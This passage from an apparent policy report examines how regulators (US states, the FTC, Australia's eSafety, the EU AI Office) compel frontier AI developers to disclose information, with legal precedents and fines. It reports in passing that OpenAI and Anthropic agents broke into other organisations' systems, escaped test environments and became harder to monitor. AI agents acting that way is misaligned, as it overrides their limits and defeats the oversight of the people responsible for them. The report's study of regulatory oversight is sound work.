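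New York has partly solved the staffing problem. Large developers will share the cost of running its office, so the budget for reading their disclosures need not compete with other state spending. Its department also has long experience of handling confidential information from banks and insurers, though it will still have to hire people who understand AI. Illinois avoids much of the hiring by making developers pay outside auditors, but the state then depends on auditors whose clients can replace them the following year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

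To address that pressure, Newsom's advisers suggested in recommendations he released on 18 November that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. In September, Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors.

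The same recommendations would also have California set safety standards, require independent tests "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An official who can order a shutdown needs to understand a model far better than an official who receives a quarterly summary, and a wrong decision could interrupt a service that millions of people use. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, so they still have time to fund the expertise before they create the new powers.

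Federal officials could probably do this work better, since they have classified facilities and years of experience in testing models. But CAISI lacked a permanent legal basis, and the federal government gave up its own reporting rule. States are filling a gap that Congress could fill itself, possibly by overriding their laws. SB 53 allows for a federal replacement by letting California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal law, even if the developer never sends the state a copy.

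Until then, three states will collect much the same information about the same few companies. Each will need experts to read it and secure computers to store it, and keeping it in three places creates more opportunities for theft. The states could share the work by agreeing on one form and one team of specialists. SB 53 does not obviously provide for this, because it names the recipients of incident reports as the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". An amendment could add New York and Illinois to that list.

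## Orders to answer questions: the US Federal Trade Commission and Australia's eSafety Commissioner

State reporting laws cover only the information that legislators thought to require. Some regulators can instead choose their own questions and order a company to answer them, without alleging that it has broken any law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, have both used this power on AI companies. Neither has a mandate to oversee frontier AI, but their questions have covered training data, testing and safeguards.

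### What the FTC can demand

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order a company to file a written report on its business, conduct and management. The commissioners approve such an inquiry by vote. The FTC (2025) describes the power as one for "wide-ranging studies that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw an order. If it refuses to answer, the FTC can sue, and a daily penalty begins 30 days after a formal notice of default. The penalty was originally $100 a day and has risen with inflation adjustments to several hundred dollars, so for a large developer a judge's order is a stronger deterrent than the fine. Wilfully making a false statement in a report is a crime.

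In September 2025 the FTC used section 6(b) to study companion chatbots, AI programs that imitate a friend or confidant. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to describe, among other things:

- the data behind any model it had developed itself, and how it had trained, tested and red-teamed that model;
- every safety measure it had considered before release, and its reasons for rejecting any of them;
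- the harms it had looked for before each release, the thresholds it had applied, and the job title of whoever approved the release;
- how it monitored its products for harm after release.

The order also covered companion products still in development. California could not demand most of this under SB 53. The question about rejected safety measures is especially useful because companies seldom publish the precautions they decided against. From their reasons, an official could learn how they weigh safety against cost and growth.

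The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It also promised ten days' notice before disclosing anything marked confidential, with some statutory exceptions, according to the cover letter from its secretary, Tabor (2025). Outsiders want this material. In January 2026 a lawyer at Normand, a firm that had sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, asked the FTC for its records on AI and harm to children and its communications with AI companies, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* (2026). A company that expects lawsuits will have its lawyers review every answer before it files.

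The FTC has kept its AI studies small. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions. This requirement would be a minor obstacle to studying frontier AI, because few companies train the most capable models.

### Two studies of AI companies

The FTC's first study of AI developers was about competition. On 25 January 2024, it sent orders to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers they had invested in, about those investments (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). Both sides of each deal had to answer, so officials could compare their accounts.

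Almost a year later, on 17 January 2025, the commissioners voted to release a staff report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC announcement that such partnerships could create lock-in, deprive start-ups of things they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. Two commissioners partly dissented, including Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. President Trump made Ferguson chairman a few days later, and within eight months Ferguson was using the same power.

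The commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the companion study. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train frontier models, so the US government has already ordered frontier developers to explain under oath what data they used and how they tested their models, at least for the models behind their companion products.

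The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders. Officials may have learned a great deal from the answers, but the public cannot tell whether the companies answered fully or what the FTC did with the information.

The FTC accused none of the seven companies of a breach, so the study counts as routine access, although it involved some suspicion. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that some firms had released AI companions without adequately checking the risks to children. It also describes the study as an "investigation" and authorises staff to use any compulsory power the FTC has.

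### The 2026 probe of AI laboratories

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it is investigating the risks that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies poses to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) contrasts this investigation with the partnerships study, which examined competition.

In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to gather information about possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to subpoena other organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC had not said by early October whether it had found any violation, but the inquiry is a formal investigation because it was looking for violations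 by particular companies.

OpenAI received both kinds of demand within about 13 months. The Act does not stop the FTC from using a company's answers to a study when it decides whom to investigate. This weakens the argument that companies will be franker in a study because nobody is accusing them of anything. Lawmakers could restore some of that frankness by barring the FTC from using a company's answers against it unless they were false. But a company could then protect itself by admitting to a serious breach in a study, so the law would have to let officials prove the same breach with other evidence.

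### Why courts enforce such orders

The Fourth Amendment protects American companies from unreasonable searches, but it gives them little protection from written questions. The main precedent is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, then used section 6 to demand detailed reports on whether they had obeyed. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC and compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate whether the law is being broken "just because it wants assurance that it is not."

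Under *Morton Salt*, the inquiry has to be within the agency's authority, the demand can't be too indefinite, and the information has to be reasonably relevant. The salt producers in that case were already under an order, but in 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld section 6(b) orders that required hundreds of large companies to supply data for economic statistics, with no suspicion of wrongdoing.

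The test still limits what the FTC could ask an AI developer, because courts judge relevance by the stated purpose of the inquiry. The companion study concerns advertising, safety and data handling in products that imitate human relationships, so OpenAI could reasonably refuse to say in that study whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen. The commissioners would have to authorise another study to ask that. They could probably do so, because section 6(b) covers the business practices of most American companies, but a developer might argue that biological weapons have little to do with competition or consumer protection.

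Under *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), another decision by the Washington appeals court, a company that objects to the burden of a demand must show more than expense. The demand must threaten to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. A frontier developer could hardly claim that about a few hundred pages of answers. It would have a better case against a demand for all records of its agents' actions, since OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs. An official could avoid this objection by asking for a sample and the company's own analysis.

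An agency's power to require answers has to come from a statute passed by Congress or a state legislature, not from *Morton Salt*. The government testers at CAISI, for example, have no such statute and have had to rely on agreements.

### When officials want to come in

Courts are stricter when officials want to enter a business or inspect its records on the spot. Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this rule down by five votes to four because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment.

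The ruling left officials with considerable power. The Court said that a city could let officers issue a simple subpoena without any evidence of a crime, provided the owner could contest it first. An officer who feared that the owner would alter the register in the meantime could guard it until the review. Inspectors can also get a warrant without suspecting anyone. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to have a warrant if an employer refused them entry, but allowed them to get one by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

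These rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners cannot expect much privacy from inspectors. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Even in those industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires that the government have a substantial interest, that the inspections be necessary, and that the law limit their time, place and scope.

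Frontier AI would be hard to add to the list of closely regulated industries today. California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and no American law requires a licence to train a model. The Court also held that ordinary business regulation did not make hotels a closely regulated industry, because by that standard most businesses would qualify.

The best argument on the other side comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines. The Court refused to require a long history of regulation, because new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could then never qualify. In *Patel*, it noted that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public. If Congress passed a detailed inspection law based on evidence that frontier models could cause mass casualties, a court might accept the comparison with nuclear power. Until then, a legislature would be unwise to rely on this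 argument.

The table applies both lines of cases to AI. Courts have not ruled on most of these forms of access, so the last column is a prediction.

| Form of access | Closest precedent | What a US law would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports, incident reports and written answers | *Morton Salt* | Legal authority, and definite and relevant questions |
| Internal documents, such as test results or samples of agent records | *Morton Salt* | The same, plus a chance to object before any penalty |
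| Hands-on access through a remote connection | Unsettled | A chance to object before testing begins, and limits on what testers can copy |
| Visits to an office or data centre | *Patel* and *Barlow's* | The company's consent, a warrant or review before entry |
| Continuous supervision by resident officials | *Patel*, with the exception for closely regulated industries | Consent, or a detailed inspection law that a court accepts under the exception |

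Remote testing is the hardest to classify. It resembles a demand for documents because the official never enters the building, but the official also uses the company's property and creates new information. Giving the developer a right to object before testing begins would hardly hinder the government, since a developer cannot easily replace a frontier model in the few days a hearing takes. But the developer could delete logs, so the law should require it to preserve them as soon as it receives the demand. An order to hand over model weights would also raise the question of whether the developer is owed compensation for its trade secrets.

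### eSafety's notices to AI companion services

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the government sets Basic Online Safety Expectations, steps that online services should take to keep users safe. A service can be penalised for refusing to report on these expectations, but not simply for failing to meet them. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, the office can issue a periodic notice, which requires reports at regular intervals, or a non-periodic notice, which requires one report. It can then publish summaries of the responses. It can also request certain information from a service within 30 days.

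Periodic notices let officials check whether a company has improved. In 2024 eSafety told eight technology companies to report every six months on how they detect and prevent child sexual abuse. eSafety's first report on their answers set a baseline, and in the second it criticised the companies for failing to look for abuse. By the third, in July 2026, Google and Snap had taken steps to detect known abuse material and Microsoft was detecting live abuse in video calls, according to Dawn's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech response*. Serious gaps remained, including in the detection of sexual blackmail.

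On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent one-off notices to four AI companion services: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It said that choosing them did not in itself mean it was more concerned about their compliance than about that of other services. The questions covered which models the services used, what checks they ran on training data, how they red-teamed the models and how many people worked on safety. eSafety published the answers in March 2026.

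eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from direct questions. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, and each had red-teamed only some of its models. Three of the services used their users' conversations to fine-tune models. All four admitted that they did not use sentiment analysis to detect distressed users, though three described other methods.

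The companies gave weaker answers about whether their safeguards worked. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording them, and Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that its monitoring methods did not produce such a number. These answers may all be honest, and an official can learn something from the fact that a company does not know how often its filter fails. But a company could also give the same answers to hide a bad result.

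The services also depended on models built by other companies, and eSafety notes that a service may not know what data its supplier used. Chai told officials that an outside partner hosted one of its models and ran the safety checks. An authority that wants to know about the underlying model therefore has to question the developer. The FTC's order deals with this by requiring a company to name whoever holds any information it lacks.

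The notices seem to have prompted some changes. Character.AI introduced age checks and removed its chat function for Australians under 18. Chub AI also withdrew from Australia, but eSafety's findings date this to 1 October, two weeks before it sent the notices. The notice therefore can't have caused the withdrawal, though earlier contact with eSafety may have. eSafety's press release nonetheless lists the withdrawal among the developments that followed the notices.

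### X Corp's missing answers

X Corp, which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, answered only part of a notice, and the resulting dispute lasted more than three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2023 | eSafety sends Twitter 31 questions about child sexual abuse material |
| 15 March 2023 | Twitter merges into X Corp |
| 29 March 2023 | X Corp meets the deadline but leaves some answers blank or incomplete |
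| 6 April 2023 | eSafety writes to X Corp and lists the gaps |
| 5 May 2023 | X Corp sends further answers |
| September 2023 | eSafety issues an infringement notice for A$610,500, which X Corp does not pay |
| October 2024 | The Federal Court rules that X Corp had to answer |
| July 2025 | The Full Federal Court rejects X Corp's appeal |
| 21 May 2026 | The Federal Court imposes a penalty of A$650,000 |

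X Corp's main defence was that eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter, a company that no longer existed by the deadline. The court rejected this argument (eSafety, 2024), and X Corp lost its appeal the next year (eSafety, *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*). AI developers also restructure and merge, so a law on access should state plainly that the duty to answer passes to the successor company.

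X Corp eventually admitted the breach and agreed the penalty with eSafety. Justice Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, approved the penalty, which was slightly below the maximum of A$687,500. X Corp also had to pay A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. He accepted the small reduction because the breach was short, this was the first such notice to Twitter, and the answers took considerable time and resources. He wrote that a penalty near the maximum would really deter a substantial corporation and would not be "simply a cost of doing business". That is optimistic, because even the maximum is a small sum for a company of X's size.

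However, eSafety did not have to wait three years for the information, because X Corp sent the further answers 72 days after the original notice and 29 days after eSafety pointed out the gaps. The litigation was about whether the company had been obliged to answer and what it should pay. An official who reads the answers promptly and writes back about any gaps may therefore get more information from a company than a court does, though the company would take the letter less seriously if it knew that nobody would ever sue.

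The case also supports keeping some answers secret. X Corp's replies described how it detects abuse material, and Wheelahan kept them off the public court file because readers could use them to evade detection. AI developers could make the same argument about the filters that stop people from getting help with weapons.

### How much the answers are worth

These orders are fairly quick. Twitter had 35 days to answer eSafety, and the FTC allowed 45. Both deadlines are too long for responding to an incident, but an official can ask about monitoring before anything goes wrong. If the FTC had asked OpenAI in January 2026, it could have had a sworn answer by March, three months before an agent entered the Medicare portal. However, someone at the FTC would have had to think of asking, and agents that break into computers are far from the agency's usual work.

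The public waits much longer for findings. The FTC's partnerships report took almost a year, and its companion study seems to have produced nothing public after more than a year. eSafety publishes faster, partly because the Online Safety Act makes publication one of the aims of its notices, while the FTC does not have to publish what it learns.

Companies can also answer accurately while revealing little. Much of the FTC's order requires documents "sufficient to show" a practice, which spares a company from searching every email but lets it choose the most flattering documents. A developer could send its written policy on red-teaming and leave out messages from engineers complaining that they had no time to follow it. Officials can reduce this risk by asking for specific records, such as the full results of the last three tests before a release.

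To guard against evasion, the FTC's order requires a company to explain why it cannot fully answer a question, and requires a company official to swear to the report. Both requirements make lying risky, but somebody still has to check the answers. eSafety states that it ran no technical tests and did no independent research to check what the four companion services told it. It expects companies to answer truthfully.

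The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, demand technical reports on AI models and summon witnesses (Hersey, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*, February 2026). The office can require a company to pay for a report by an expert the office has approved, and the expert can examine the system instead of relying on the company's description. The office can use this power only for data protection, so it could ask what personal information went into a model but probably not whether the model can write malware.

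The FTC could ask the Commerce Department's testers, who already work with the models, to check a developer's claims about its safeguards. This would catch some false answers without giving the FTC a new inspection power. But developers volunteer for this testing and might stop if it helped the FTC sue them.

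## The European Union: documents kept ready, requests and evaluations

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to prepare a file on each general-purpose model before any official asks for it, whereas the FTC and eSafety depend on a company having recorded what they want to know. The European Commission can request this file, ask further questions, test the model, order changes and impose fines. Its AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

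### What the file contains

Article 53 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, but only has to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Developers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their model is among the most powerful.

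The table condenses the Act's list of contents, using two online copies of the law, Prighter's *Annex XI* and Springlex's *Annex 11*.

| Subject | What the file must describe |
|---|---|
| Purpose and release | The model's intended tasks, the rules for using it, its release date and how the company distributes it |
| Architecture and parameters | The model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the form of its inputs and outputs |
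| Design and training | Training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Data | The type and origin of the data, how the company obtained, selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and the measures for detecting unsuitable sources and bias |
| Computing power | The number of operations, the training time, and known or estimated energy use |
| Testing | Evaluation results; for the most powerful models, also the testing strategy and any red-teaming |

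These items cover much of what an official might want to know about how a company built a model. The company has some leeway, because it provides them "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The list doesn't include the company's security measures, its internal use of the model or how it monitors its agents.

Some files are also not required yet. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

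### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act imposes further duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will.

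Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta is the most prominent developer that refused (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

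The Code asks signatories for two main safety documents. The first is a safety and security framework, a company-wide policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The second is a model report, which describes a particular model, the tests the company and outsiders ran on it, its safeguards and the company's reasons for considering its release acceptable. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

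Model reports are due on a schedule, and they arrive sooner than the answers due under the abandoned American rule. The AI Office should have a model's report by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. Either way, officials don't get time to study the report before the model is released to the public.

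The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, counted from when it learns that the model was likely involved. OpenAI signed the Code, so if the Medicare breach had happened to a European agency and met the Code's definition of a serious incident, waiting four weeks after discovery to report it would have missed the deadline.

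A company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while others can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. This difference is reasonable for paperwork that signatories have already sent. Trusting their claims more would be a mistake, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

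### From a request to a fine

The current text of *Article 91*, reproduced on the European Commission's page, allows officials to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Officials can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

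A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request. At least a third of its members must agree, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the panel must need the information for its own work. This lets people outside the Commission raise a question that officials have overlooked.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of representatives from the EU's member countries. The European Commission's *Article 92* page also lists investigating systemic risks at EU level as a ground for testing. On that ground, the office doesn't have to suspect a breach or send a request first. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

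In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how far that access can go. Testers may get the same access as the company's own employees. They may also get access to the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and be able to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the test. No American or British tester has a comparable legal right.

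The regulation also allows the Commission to make a company switch off any logging that would record the officials' tests, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This stops a developer from learning the test questions. But if someone stole a tester's password and copied the weights, the missing logs would make the theft harder to trace. It would be safer to keep the logs but let only the Commission or a third party read them.

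Outside experts must be independent of the developer. The Commission considers any contracts they have had with the developer or other AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Independent experts may be hard to find, because the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

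Christoph gives a general ceiling on fines of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access. But under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the higher ceiling applies to ignored requests, misleading answers and refused access as well as to other breaches. Christoph may have confused two sets of rules, since Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, gives the lower figures as the ceiling for companies that mislead national authorities about AI systems.

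The larger of the two amounts applies, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A large developer could treat California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation as a business expense, but it could hardly treat the European maximum that way.

### Access by invitation

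Until August 2026 the Commission could not enforce any of these duties, and it could examine a model only if the developer agreed. Earlier that year, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" about Anthropic's Mythos, the model that had started the debate about AI and hacking, without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

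Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. He also could not yet say which EU body would use OpenAI's model or how it would keep that access secure. So Anthropic's caution doesn't fully explain the delay. A developer could reasonably want to know who would have its most dangerous model, and on what computers, before agreeing to provide access.

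OpenAI addressed its offer to possible customers as well as regulators. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, wrote to the Commission and national governments about "democratising access to the defensive tools", according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Officials who are allowed to use a security product can't necessarily test it with its safeguards off or see how the company trained it.

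Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" from August.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the EU authorities, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Virkkunen had announced the requests by 26 August in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She also posted about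 them on LinkedIn that weekend, which may be where the later date comes from.

Some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, one of the two subjects the requests covered. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how the developers prevented "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored a model after release. Constantin reports that the security questions also covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. The technical file does not cover several of these subjects.

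The second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. That article and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) apply the figure of 30 to both subjects together, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

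According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for AI systems, meaning products built on models. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, doesn't make this distinction. Under that article, the company "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

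In practice, the Commission seems to proceed in two steps. Euractiv reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine. Article 91 does not require a second request, however, so a company would be unwise to rely on receiving one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | Probable date of the first requests |
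| 1 September | The Commission confirms that more than 30 companies have received them |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control; news agencies name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions about incidents |
| 9 November | Virkkunen says that every company has answered the August safety questions |
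| Early December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies |

The leading developers answered within 11 weeks, without a court case or a fine. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists the Commission's November questions: how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

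In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Her questions could help uncover incidents the companies don't know about, which incident reports can't do, because a company that has to count its incidents must first search its records for them. OpenAI did such a search only after the Hugging Face attack.

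### Who checks the answers

The AI Office has about 140 staff, and 40 of them worked on AI safety at the time of Agence Europe's report, before enforcement began. They now have to read replies from the leading developers, model reports from signatories, and incident reports. Christoph says that the team overseeing the most powerful models is small, and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

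Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November, arguing that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The Commission has started to prepare for this. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and is building secure environments where it can examine models itself.

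A Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". The Commission has much stronger powers of hands-on access than the British Institute, but it has yet to use its power to demand access, while the Institute has published results from tests of frontier models.

### Routine access or the start of an investigation?

Recital 164, part of the Act's introductory text, supports both descriptions. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164*, it first says that the AI Office should be able to "monitor the effective implementation" of the duties, which sounds like routine supervision. The next sentence says the office should be able to "investigate possible infringements" and lists requests for documents and information among the means of doing so.

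Under the July regulation, the Commission can use all its powers, including the power to test a model, before it opens a formal proceeding. But the regulation still treats a request as a step in an investigation for the purpose of time limits. The Commission normally has five years to fine a company, and each request restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A seemingly routine questionnaire may therefore leave a company exposed to a fine for longer.

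The August requests count as routine access in this report because the Commission had not opened a proceeding against any recipient. But some reflected more suspicion than others. The copyright questions went to companies that had apparently failed to publish a document or answer a letter, while the safety questions went to leading developers, some of which had done nothing to attract attention. By November, officials were asking two named companies about known incidents, which is close to an investigation.

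October press reports that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have referred to such requests, because formal proceedings had still not begun in December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January. It dates the questions about incidents to October, but the Portuguese newspapers, which interviewed Virkkunen, date them to 6 November, so the Commission may have asked twice.

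If the proceedings go ahead, OpenAI and Anthropic will have gone from a questionnaire to a formal investigation in about four months, and other developers may answer the next questionnaire more defensively. The Commission could reduce this effect by separating routine letters from those based on suspicion. It would send routine letters with the same questions to every developer of the most powerful models on a fixed date, and when it wrote because of a suspicion, it would say so. In May, Christoph suggested something like the routine letter when he proposed that the office begin by asking all signatories how they were keeping their commitments.

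Asking companies identical questions would also help the EU answer accusations of political bias. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The August requests are hard to describe as targeting American companies because they also went to European and Asian firms. The November questions went only to two American companies, but these had the best-documented incidents.

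### How far a request can go

The word "necessary" in Article 91 applies to additional information and not, on its face, to the technical file. The AI Office can probably ask for the file without explaining why it needs it, because the law requires the company to keep it ready for such requests. For anything else, officials should be able to connect each question to a duty in the Act. A question about how a company detects escaped agents relates to its duty to report incidents, while a question about its advertising plans would be harder to justify.

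EU courts have overturned a request for information because it was too vague. In 2011 the Commission, which suspected cement makers of running a cartel, ordered HeidelbergCement to supply detailed information about its business in 12 countries over ten years. The Court of Justice annulled the order in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission had explained its suspicions so briefly and generally that neither the company nor the Court could tell whether the Commission needed the answers. The Court considered that officials should have been able to explain more by then, since they had begun inspecting cement companies more than two years earlier.

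That reasoning gives the AI Office more freedom at the start than later. Its purpose under Article 91 is to assess compliance, so a first request has to name the duty it concerns but not a suspected breach. By November the office knew of particular incidents. A demand for "all information relating to safety" at that stage would have invited the same objection as the cement order. Questions about the number, place and cause of the incidents would have been much less open to that objection.

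A request can be lawful even if answering it takes a lot of work. In 2021 the Court upheld an extensive request to Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, despite the company's complaints about the burden. Like Qualcomm, frontier developers are large companies, and the Act already requires them to keep much of what officials would ask for.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but can't force it to admit that it broke the law. If courts apply this protection to the AI Act, the office could ask OpenAI when its agents left their test environment and who noticed, but could not ask it to confirm that its safeguards were illegal.

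It is less clear when a company can take its objection to court. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms, and HeidelbergCement was challenging a formal decision, but a letter titled "simple request" may not count as one. If it doesn't, a company that thought a question unlawful might have to refuse to answer and then contest a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, so most would probably answer. A quick way to challenge a question before answering it, like the one the US Supreme Court required for hotel inspections in *Patel*, would be fairer and would take the Commission little time.

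Trade secrets have somewhat better protection. The July regulation generally forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains for a formal proceeding. It also requires outside experts to keep the information confidential and secure, and the Commission must check their security before appointing them.

### Models used only inside a company

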